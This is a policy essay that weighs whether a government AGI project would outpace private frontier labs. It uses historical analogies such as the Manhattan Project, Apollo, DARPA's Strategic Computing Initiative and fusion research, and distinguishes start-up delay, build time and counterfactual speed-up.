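# Historical analogies for government and private speed in building AGI

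## What is being compared, and what would count as evidence about speed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The organisations nearest to building it are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2024 American officials and commentators have argued over whether a government project would get there sooner. People who fear that China will build AGI first see greater speed as a reason to start such a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists an arms race among the drawbacks of a national project, so on that view speed is closer to a reason against one.

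Neither side can cite a direct test, because no government has carried an AGI project through to a result. In late 2026 the strongest models come from private labs. Even the American government's AI agents for science run on company products. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes them as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". China's government funds AGI research, but that is much less than ordering a system and taking delivery of it. As examples of this funding, Benson Pham, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and to municipal five-year plans.

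The older cases people usually reason from are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; Apollo, which put Americans on the moon; DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research; and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly.

### Five arrangements under one name

A state AGI project is an effort in which a government decides whether and when to build the system and acquires the result, regardless of who employs the researchers. This definition covers very different arrangements, and two people who both want "a Manhattan Project for AI" may have different precedents in mind.

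The mildest arrangement is a contract with one lab. The researchers stay with their employer, and the government sets the goal and pays. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors at Hanford under this kind of contract.

A consortium would spread the work over several firms. Pham's model is SEMATECH, a partnership that the United States set up in the 1980s to counter Japanese competition in computer chips. Fourteen chip companies paid half of its $200 million annual budget, the Defense Department paid the other half, and the companies set the research agenda. Pham wants a similar National AGI Consortium that would be banned from developing its own AGI products. By the definition above, this is not a state AGI project, because the firms would keep building whatever they liked on their own schedules. Writers on this subject fairly often confuse whether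 a government can speed up an industry, which SEMATECH is evidence about, with whether it can outpace one.

A forced merger is a form of centralisation that combines several AGI efforts into one or closes all but one. Barnett and Scher leave it as an open research question how a national project would bring in the other AI projects, at home and abroad. The nearest precedent is probably the gathering of physicists from several universities at Los Alamos in 1943. But those physicists did not work for rival companies with shareholders and customers, so the precedent offers little evidence about combining such companies, which is the difficult part.

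Los Alamos is the model for a government laboratory. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Army would do for AI what it did in the 1940s, when it built, guarded and supplied the secret towns while scientists made the breakthroughs.

Some people also advocate outright nationalisation, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who objects in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. His argument is about control and would hold even if nationalisation slowed the work down. The obvious American precedent, the wartime takeover of the railways in 1917, put operating businesses under public management and didn't involve inventing anything, so it provides little evidence about how fast a nationalised lab would invent.

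### How the comparison entered American policy

Analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one, and traces it through government rhetoric.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give parts of the AI supply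 chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that sets which orders American suppliers must fill first.

Read literally, the recommendation is for a purchasing programme, resembling DuPont at Hanford more than Los Alamos. It contains no argument that this arrangement would be faster than leaving the companies alone. The Commission also sets two different standards in its definition of AGI. It first describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme might meet the first standard well before the second.

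On 25 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a press conference outside Robert Oppenheimer's house at Los Alamos that the AI race "is Manhattan Project 2", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. Wright wanted to beat China at AI, but the job he gave the national laboratories was to help revive commercial nuclear power, which is a plan to supply electricity to whoever builds the models.

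Nine months later, the comparison appeared in a presidential order, published in the Federal Register. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge of building an "American Science and Security Platform", a single system joining the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. The department had only 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, 90 to inventory federal computing resources, and 270 to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

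The order does not mention AGI or set a target for a general-purpose model. The aim, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, is to double scientific productivity within a decade. The frontier labs appear as suppliers, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as partners. The mission comes closest to building its own model with a planned family of openly downloadable models for scientific work, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August. A company called Arcee is helping to develop the first. A commentary in the South China Morning Post described the change since the 1940s as a fall from owner to tenant, which is harsh but accurate enough about the models.

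Funding also limits the Genesis Mission, according to its director, Darío Gil, who told Wilkinson (2026) that the mission is a decade-long endeavour. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Wilkinson reported that both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three offices. Industry partners had pledged $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to their models, and some fifteen agencies had committed more than $5 billion.

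On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use with "super intelligence", and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. By October the Department of Energy was presenting the Genesis Mission's 297 first-year projects under the new name in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They are the same kind of science projects as before. Trump has also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Neither the new names nor the Force's coordinating role shows that Washington is building superintelligence.

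For now, the American government is a customer and partner of the frontier labs. Barnett and Scher call this kind of world "Light-Touch" and contrast it with a "US National Project", a scenario they base partly on a forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People who call a past programme fast can mean any of three things. They can mean that it had a short start-up delay, which is the time between the first serious warning or proposal and a fully funded programme. They can mean that it had a short build, which is the time between launch and result. Or they can mean that it had a large counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner the result came than it would have without the programme.

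Build time, start-up delay and counterfactual speed-up can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose scientists propose a new kind of battery in year 0. The government argues about it for six years, then pays for a full programme, which delivers the battery in year 9. The three-year build seems fast, but it followed a six-year start-up delay. Measuring the counterfactual speed-up requires an estimate of when the battery would have arrived without the programme. If a private firm was on course to finish in year 10, the programme gained one year. If no firm would have finished until year 20, it gained eleven. The programme's own record would be the same in both cases.

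The speed-up can also be negative. Suppose the firm was on course to finish in year 8, but the programme hired away its engineers and the firm never finished. The country then got its battery a year later than it would have from the firm, even though the programme took only three years to build it. This is the relevant case for any AGI project that would absorb the existing labs.

Most appeals to history quote build times, because those are easy to look up. Some add spending as a share of GDP, which measures effort but doesn't directly measure speed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) made a claim that is harder to support, that the Manhattan Project's sprint made the bomb arrive earlier. Testing that claim requires estimating who else might have built a bomb, and when, as well as knowing the project's dates. One relevant fact is that Hitler decided against a German sprint in June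 1942, after advisers estimated that a weapon would take three or four years.

### What a precedent must share with AI

The features that have to match depend on which kind of speed is at issue.

Start-up delay comes mostly from politics and budgeting, which work in much the same way for any technology, so even Genesis provides some evidence about it. Wilkinson found that a year after the Genesis order, which invoked the Manhattan Project, Congress still had no 2027 budget for it and the national laboratories were running on the previous year's funding levels. This evidence applies only to ordinary conditions, since a government that believed it was about to lose a war would presumably move faster.

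How much state backing shortened build time depended on what was holding the work up. Wartime governments could commandeer land, labour and scarce materials, which greatly helped programmes that were short of them. The precedent carries over to AGI if the labs lack something that a government can supply. Pham thinks they do, citing the need for government permits and waits of up to seven years in some places to connect data centres to the electricity grid. If he is right, wartime mobilisation is a fair comparison for getting power and permits. But a priority rating on chips and electrical transformers would help much less if progress depends mainly on research ideas.

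How much a state project speeds up AGI depends on what would have happened without it, and on this point the standard precedent, the Manhattan Project, fits worst. No American company in 1942 was building an atomic bomb to sell. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that with AI the main actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector, which is already spending heavily in a race for market share. To speed up AGI, a state project would have to be faster than those companies, or faster than they would have been if the state had left them alone.

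Many other differences between AI and the bomb do not matter for speed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but the review has no heading for whether states build faster than companies. One difference Hatz lists is that software is hard to inspect, which is a serious problem for an arms-control treaty but has almost no bearing on how quickly anyone finishes a model. She also lists the dominance of private industry, which matters for both treaties and speed.

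Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that its main uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use nuclear history to find a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, learn from policies that failed, and conceive of ambitious proposals. That seems right for governance, but the claim that AGI would arrive sooner under a government *because the bomb did* does require the technologies to be alike.

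The method has two weaknesses even when a case is well matched. The first is that there are few cases. Hatz cites earlier researchers who warned that the birth of nuclear weapons is a sample of one whose record may be biased, and that history offers no direct counterfactuals, such as the 1940s without the Manhattan Project. Larger samples exist, including a dataset of 35 past innovations, but the public argument relies on a few famous cases.

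The second is that people choose those names because the programmes worked. Pham's essay, for example, presents all three of its models as triumphs: DARPA, SEMATECH and the War Production Board, which ran American industrial mobilisation in the Second World War. The only slow programme it mentions is the recent subsidy law for chip factories, which Pham treats as a lesson in bad design rather than a reason to expect less of such programmes in general.

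A fair estimate needs a reference class, a set of past cases that share a relevant feature, chosen before anyone looks at how they turned out. If the feature is "an urgent, well-funded government programme against a feared rival", the class must include the American programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It began in 1946 and continued through years of high Cold War tension, but no nuclear-powered aircraft had flown by the time President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

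## Do the Manhattan Project and Apollo show that a government could build AGI faster?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium would soon be possible. American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, 71 months later. People who cite the Manhattan Project as proof of government speed are usually thinking of the second half of that period.

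### The dates of the Manhattan Project

Roosevelt appointed a small Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000 for materials that Szilard and Enrico Fermi needed for chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University. Private foundations paid for most of the American work in 1939 and 1940, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). By November 1941 a federal agency had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total. Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, compares that figure with the several million dollars that the same agency had approved for one radar laboratory.

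The government could already fund research quickly when officials expected it to matter in the war. They had fair reasons to doubt that uranium research would. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee thought a bomb could not be ready before 1945, which was correct.

The mood changed when a British group called the MAUD Committee estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft of the committee's report in July 1941 and acted on it immediately. The common story that American officials ignored the report for months may be true of the Uranium Committee. Bush put the case to Roosevelt in October, and in December, the month of Pearl Harbor,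 the government decided on a full effort.

On those dates the start-up delay was about 28 months and the build took about 43. December 1941 is an early date for a "fully funded" programme, though. One of that month's grants, to Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, was for only $400,000, and the project's leaders did not recommend full production planning until May 1942. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak counts instead from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. That shortens the build to 34 months but lengthens the delay to 37, so the total is still about 71 months.

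The build was quick partly because the project spent money to save time. In May 1942 its leaders could not tell which of four methods would best produce the bomb's explosive material, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped one and took the other three to full scale without pilot plants. Fermi's team did not achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until about three weeks later.

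State powers helped too. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project 15,000 tons of silver, as Barak recounts. But those powers did not guarantee speed. Colonel James Marshall, whom the Army first put in charge, delayed buying an excellent production site in Tennessee pending further study, while Groves secured it within two days of his appointment.

Secrecy also prevented delays over funding in Congress. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that Vannevar Bush kept Congress out and Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds. The cost then rose from Bush's estimate of $400 million to about $2 billion without an open fight over appropriations. A state AGI project would probably need far more money and could not hide it. The Genesis Mission's budget trouble is a better guide to how Congress treats such requests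 in peacetime.

None of this measures how much time the government projects saved. Barak guesses that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. That seems plausible, because Germany never committed the resources and Britain was short of people.

### Late, then fast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Project*, from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, gives the Manhattan Project's slow start as much weight as its quick build. He recounts the government's initial $6,000 grant for Fermi's research and Szilard's belief that official slowness delayed the work by at least a year. He expects the US government to respond to AGI the same way, late and clumsily at first, then mobilising at extraordinary speed. He also cites March 2020, when Congress responded to covid within weeks by appropriating more than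 a tenth of GDP.

This is a reasonable forecast of start-up delay. It is weaker evidence about build time, because much of the covid money went out as payments to households and businesses, and sending payments is easier than running a research programme.

Speed is a small part of why Aschenbrenner wants a government project. He thinks that private labs cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and that this is almost reason enough by itself. He also thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as superintelligence, and that a government chain of command would take safety decisions more seriously than competing startups would. He does say the project would pool the best scientists and chips and build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time, but he offers no precedent for merging rival companies quickly.

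His own dates make it hard to see the project as a way to get AGI sooner. He expects it to begin by 2028 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. A programme that started at the end of 2027 and took as long as the Manhattan Project would finish in the middle of 2031, so his schedule works only if the frontier labs have done most of the work before the government steps in.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. Washington's language has certainly become sombre, but at the end of 2026 the labs have not merged. His forecast runs until 2028, so it has not failed. But if we count from the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation of November 2024, 25 months have passed without a funded programme to build AGI, and in March 2027 the delay will be as long as the Manhattan Project's was.

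Gibbons also applies the nuclear comparison to command, likening the heads of AI companies, who decide alone whether to release a model, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have tried to limit that presidential power, and polls find most Americans uncomfortable with it. Putting AGI under the president would therefore not solve the problem she describes, because one person could still decide alone. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the dangers of AI, so her argument gives little support to building AGI faster.

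### Did anyone else have a bomb project to merge?

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a blog post written for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) weighed the case for centralisation mainly on grounds of safety and power. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that they had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralisation would massively slow AI progress.

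Another commenter asked whether central control had slowed the American nuclear programme. Wentworth answered that the Manhattan Project clearly sped things up, but only because there had been "basically zero Western groups and zero dollars" working on a bomb before it. He saw the project as an example of starting work rather than centralising work already under way.

Taken literally, his premise is wrong. Britain had a dedicated bomb committee from the spring of 1940, and British researchers led work on gaseous diffusion, one of the main methods of enriching uranium. American universities were studying both enrichment and chain reactions. The British report persuaded Bush.

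But Wentworth is nearly right about the money. Washington had approved $300,000 by November 1941, and the project went on to spend about $2 billion. No company was racing to sell a bomb, so the government also had no successful private effort to disrupt.

Wentworth's example of centralising an active field is nuclear fusion research, the attempt to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. He says that in the 1960s many fusion projects were running and people were learning quickly, but that the field then centralised and "progress slowed to a crawl".

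A critic in the comment thread thought the argument reversed cause and effect, and that fusion centralised because it was hard. On this account, fusion had to wait for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, which also explain the recent boom in fusion startups.

Wentworth replied with a more detailed history. One faction favored the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, and had formulas called scaling laws that predicted how its performance would improve with size. The faction argued for spending the money on one very large machine instead of many small ones, and it won the contest for government funding for about half a century. New materials later made the same strategy feasible for private investors. Wentworth suspects that far better designs exist, and that nobody found them because the tokamak faction got the funding.

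A third participant added that perhaps half of this century's fusion companies use other designs, some dating from the 1960s, and that researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s. The critic replied that advances in materials and magnets had themselves depended on better computers.

Neither side proves its case. Investors' interest in the older designs suggests that public funders dropped them too early, but it doesn't show that any of them would have worked sooner. Wentworth's counterfactual depends on a superior design having been available decades ago, and no one in the thread identifies one. The critic never explains why so many different designs attracted money in the same few years.

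The fusion story at least illustrates one way centralisation can do harm, by leaving rival approaches without a funder. The Manhattan Project largely avoided this by paying several laboratories to compete over how to make the bomb's material. A merged AI project could do the same, but its managers would have to keep funding methods that looked second best while under pressure to put every chip into the leading one. A merger would do less harm of this kind if the private labs had already converged on one method.

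Not everyone in this debate sees slowness as a drawback. Hadshar and Davidson had listed bureaucracy as a reason why a merged project might not extend the American lead over China. They understood Wentworth to be treating the delay as a point in favour of centralisation, because it would give people more time to make AI safe. Another commenter agreed with Wentworth that a merger would probably slow progress a lot. He thought the fastest route to AGI was a looser arrangement, with light government involvement and more money for companies that kept racing.

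### When a crash programme helps

A government with unlimited funds could not have built an atomic bomb in 1935. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that even spending 40% of American GDP from 1932 would probably have failed, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. Physicists had not discovered fission, let alone divided the work of building a bomb into tasks such as enriching uranium or shaping explosives.

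Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how many people can usefully work on different parts of a problem at once. They say a field has reached the "runway" when the surface area is large enough for a massive engineering effort to solve the problem within several years.

How much a project speeds up with extra resources depends on how much of its work can be done in parallel. Suppose a technology needs ten more years of work at the current pace. If eight of those years are tasks that can be done in parallel and two are steps that must follow one another, ten times the resources could at best cut the total to 2.8 years (8 ÷ 10, plus 2). If only two years of the work can be done in parallel, the same increase could at best cut the total to 8.2 years.

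The Manhattan Project was close to the first case. According to Wellerstein, about 80% of the money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the plutonium and enriched uranium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the scientific centre. Builders could work on several plants at once.

Levin and Maas list six signs that AGI has reached the same stage:

- researchers have divided the problem into well-defined parts
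- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of compute, data or money will buy
- progress depends more on capital than on rare insights
- several approaches are available in parallel
- experiments give quick results
- labs and governments behave as if they know how to use far larger sums

In 2020, the last sign suggested that AGI was not yet close enough to reach through an all-out effort. No AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and Levin and Maas reasoned that technology companies would be investing much more if anyone could show that AGI was that close. The companies have since begun investing much more, which by Levin and Maas's test is evidence that at least the investors believe AGI is now close enough.

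The growth of private labs also undermines the case for a state sprint. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they considered beyond private means. A government could reach that multiple fairly cheaply when labs were small, but it must spend more to make the same difference as they grow. The conditions that would make a crash programme worthwhile also attracted private companies, which acted before governments did.

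Two philosophers and historians of science had reached a more sceptical conclusion a year earlier. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), gave these differences:

1. Physicists had done the hard science before the project began, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence.
2. The bomb was a well-defined technical problem with an unmistakable test of success.
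3. Emigration from Europe and wartime conscription had gathered the world's experts behind one goal.
4. Governments were not going to spend comparable sums on any single AI project.
5. Fear of a Nazi bomb created an urgency that AI lacked.

The first point, that there is no accepted theory of intelligence, is still true, but it has not stopped the labs from building general-purpose models that write software and prove new mathematics. The point about investment has held up worst. Martin and Halina thought that AI might attract Manhattan-scale sums worldwide over several decades. Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027.

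The second difference still partly holds. Labs now have well-defined engineering targets, but AGI has no equivalent of the desert test that showed the bomb worked. A government would find it difficult to write a contract for delivering AGI, and might declare success early or keep changing the goal. The third difference still holds, because the experts work for competing companies. The urgency is now somewhat closer to that of the 1940s, as American officials constantly talk of a race with China, but fear of a rival in peacetime doesn't give a president Roosevelt's wartime powers.

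### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, about 98 months later. Kennedy's request came only six weeks after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, so Apollo's start-up delay looks far shorter than the Manhattan Project's, but Kennedy was expanding an existing agency. NASA, founded in 1958, was already working on large rockets.

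Apollo is excellent evidence that governments can meet a deadline. Its goal was public, fixed and easy to verify, and NASA was the only customer, so contractors did not have to choose between the Moon and a more profitable product. But Apollo is almost useless for judging whether governments outpace companies, because no company was trying to land people on the Moon. For that reason alone, the programme probably made a landing happen much sooner than it otherwise would have. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service noted in a 2009 paper on energy policy, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, that neither programme had to produce something commercially viable. AGI developers, by contrast, have paying customers for each intermediate model, who help to fund the next one.

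Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, nevertheless want an AGI programme modelled on Apollo rather than on the Manhattan Project. Both programmes cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, but Apollo was civilian and public, and it paid for scholarships and school programmes. They argue that secret military development of AGI would concentrate power and destroy public trust, much as the association with weapons damaged nuclear energy.

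Most of their proposals are about who benefits from AI and how widely people use it. They want AI education, help for small businesses, applications in health care and schools, safety research, and diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China. "Inventing cutting-edge AI isn't enough", they write. They never compare how long the two programmes took. Apollo took more than twice as long as the Manhattan Project, so it would be the worse model for speed. Its reputation for uniting the country is partly hindsight. Wellerstein notes that many people at the time saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda.

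Chessen and Martell do make two suggestions that could speed up AGI itself, neither of which requires the government to build it. They would expand electricity production, which would help if a shortage of power is holding the labs back. They would also fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, because private investment leans so heavily towards it. This is close to Wentworth's complaint about fusion, except that here private investment has narrowed the research and government funding would broaden it.

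## What do DARPA, government computing programmes and Bell Labs show?

The American government has already run one programme to build machine intelligence. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners hoped to produce computers that could see, speak and reason. That goal makes the programme a much closer precedent for a state AGI project than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing.

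### Strategic Computing

DARPA tried to advance a set of connected technologies together, whereas research agencies usually fund one problem at a time or spread money across a field. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid. The base was shared facilities, such as a chip-making service. The layers above were, in order, faster chips, computers that ran many processors in parallel, and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. DARPA also offered each military service something it could use: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-management software for the Navy.

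All three products depended on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second, according to Roland and Shiman's book, as quoted in Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*. Faster computers could provide the speed, but people still had to write the rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had taken twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a general-purpose expert system.

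The start-up delay was short. Japan announced a rival programme in 1982, and DARPA published its full plan in October 1983 (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). Like NASA with Apollo, DARPA was expanding work it already did.

The faster hardware arrived, but the expert systems didn't scale up with it. As programmers added rules, the number of possible combinations exploded, and the systems performed poorly on raw data such as images and sound. Four years in, DARPA was preparing to end the IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts.

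Shadows, patches of new asphalt and sunlight glinting off pebbles confused the eight-ton driverless vehicle. Its engineers also had to pass a series of scheduled demonstrations, so they built whatever the next one required. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and its developers couldn't test it in a parking lot. Apollo's deadline had worked well because landing on the Moon was itself the goal. The driving demonstrations were only a stand-in for general machine vision, and engineers could pass them without getting much closer to it. A state AGI project would face the same problem if officials tied its funding to benchmark scores.

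Strategic Computing did produce useful things. DART, a logistics planner from the programme, helped the military in the first Gulf War and reportedly saved the Pentagon more than the whole initiative had cost. MOSIS, the chip-making service, let researchers email in a design and get a working chip back within two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. However, DARPA had started funding it before Strategic Computing began. The programme also showed that computers with thousands of weak processors could do valuable work. Thinking Machines, the company that made the programme's best-known parallel computers, sold 90% of them to federal agencies or defence contractors and filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

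### Bad management or bad timing?

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. The trouble began with a disagreement between its two founders. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology and see which applications it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted military applications to set the research agenda, because Congress would pay for those. The published plan included both approaches without choosing between them. Both men left in 1985, and their successors reorganised the work repeatedly. Congress cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget at the end of 1985, and automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit followed.

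If management was the cause, a state AGI project could have the same problem, since staff turnover and unreliable budgets are common in government. But Gwern thinks the managers hardly mattered. He argues that expert systems were a dead end, and that neural networks, the method behind today's AI, needed computers thousands of times faster and datasets thousands of times larger than anyone had in the 1980s. Roland and Shiman call the management erratic but partly agree with Gwern. They conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go", which was towards high-performance computing.

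Companies selling expert systems to ordinary customers got no further than DARPA did, which suggests that government control wasn't holding the technology back. Many of these firms collapsed in the late 1980s, in the slump known as the AI winter, and those that survived sold narrower products. The comparison is imperfect, because IntelliCorp and Teknowledge were DARPA contractors as well as commercial firms, and Gwern thinks the end of Strategic Computing helped to cause the slump. Still, nobody built the general-purpose expert system that DARPA wanted, with public or private funding. Bad timing is therefore a much better explanation than government control for the failure to reach machine intelligence, though steadier management might have wasted less money.

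John Alic is more cautious in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. He says no one can know what DARPA would have achieved if it had stuck to its original plan. He also thinks "failure" is a misleading label for a programme with so many different aims.

Salisbury takes Strategic Computing as a warning to the Pentagon against over-promising on grand AI projects. Part of her evidence is that more computing power did not solve the problem. That evidence applies poorly to the 2020s, because neural networks do improve as developers add compute and data. The main technical reason the programme fell short is therefore not a reason to expect the same of a state AGI project. Her warning about promises and schedules and the example of the budget cuts still apply.

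Japan's rival programme, the Fifth Generation project, also aimed at AI, and one of its main motives was machine translation. It left Japan with better computing infrastructure, but Japan did not overtake the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman credit that lead only partly to Strategic Computing, and also to chip and computer makers, Microsoft and even the entertainment industry. The Japanese announcement helped DARPA get money quickly, although many specialists doubted at the time that the project would achieve much. Fear of a foreign programme can therefore shorten the start-up delay even when that programme is not close to succeeding.

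### What DARPA does well

Strategic Computing was unusual for DARPA in having such a detailed master plan. The agency normally hires programme managers and gives them wide discretion to fund researchers at universities and companies. Staff like to describe themselves as "75 entrepreneurs held together by a common travel agent". A project starts with a small grant and gets more if it works. Stephen Squires, who ran much of Strategic Computing's hardware research, made this a rule. Almost any good idea could qualify for a little money, but a large budget required evidence that the idea would scale.

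The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, whom Gwern quotes, think this model suits early-stage technologies in fields where good ideas go unfunded. It could suit Chessen and Martell's proposal to fund alternatives to the transformer. It would probably not suit an attempt to outpace companies that already know what they want to build and are spending heavily on it.

DARPA's most famous success is ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* dates its first message to 29 October 1969. The network and its successors then grew slowly, and Alic notes that hardly anyone outside their users had heard of them until the mid-1990s, about 25 years after that message. ARPANET may still have brought the internet about much sooner, because DARPA paid for it long before there was a mass market. But this is evidence for governments starting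 a field early and waiting for it to grow, which is very different from winning a race.

AI itself began with private money. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name was funded by a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and its organisers included Claude Shannon of Bell Labs and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how IBM then lost interest, with an internal report around 1960 arguing strongly against broad support for AI. DARPA set up its computing office in 1962, turned a few small university projects into a large field, and supplied most American funding for AI research into the 1990s.

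This is probably the best evidence that government money has ever sped up AI. One of the field's most important private backers had just reduced its support, so much of the research might not have happened for years without DARPA. By the same reasoning, public money should speed up AI less now, because private backers are increasing their support.

### The dispute over public AI

Some people want the government to do more than fund research. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) call for publicly owned data centres, publicly built models and a large government AI workforce. They also want private AI companies to be regulated like public utilities. They anticipate the objection that the government "cannot build, hire or innovate fast enough" and reply that it ignores American history, citing the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet and Operation Warp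 Speed, the 2020 programme to speed up covid vaccines.

That list omits Strategic Computing, and its cases show different things. Warp Speed is the most relevant, because drug companies already had commercial reasons to make vaccines and the government paid them to do it faster. It supports contracts with existing companies much more than a separate public system.

Sitaraman and Pascal say that public AI would exist alongside private AI, and they want it in large part for independence from a few powerful companies. A public system could provide that even if its models were a year behind. But they also claim that public AI would increase innovation and that contracting out is slower than doing the work in-house.

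Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving into commercial AI infrastructure, published an irritated line-by-line reply, *A critique of the call for public AI*, in October 2024. He flatly denies that in-house work is faster, though neither side gives data on this point. His main objection is that the government can't hire the people, because it would have to pay leading AI researchers more than it pays the president and ask them to work in a slower organisation. He also points out that contractors already run the national laboratories' big computing centres, so a fully public system would have to replace the arrangement the government has the most experience with.

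As a test, Lockwood would like to see one of the government's top supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to convergence, meaning until further training stops improving it, rather than "for just a few steps" followed by a paper. The laboratories' machines are very fast, but he considers them far behind commercial AI systems at keeping a huge job running. Budget standoffs in Congress could also leave expensive chips idle for weeks, a risk that private data centres don't have.

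He thinks that, historically, the government has innovated where there was no commercial interest, as with the Moon landing and nuclear weapons. This explains most of Sitaraman and Pascal's examples, but it is too strong as a general rule, because Operation Warp Speed succeeded in a commercial industry.

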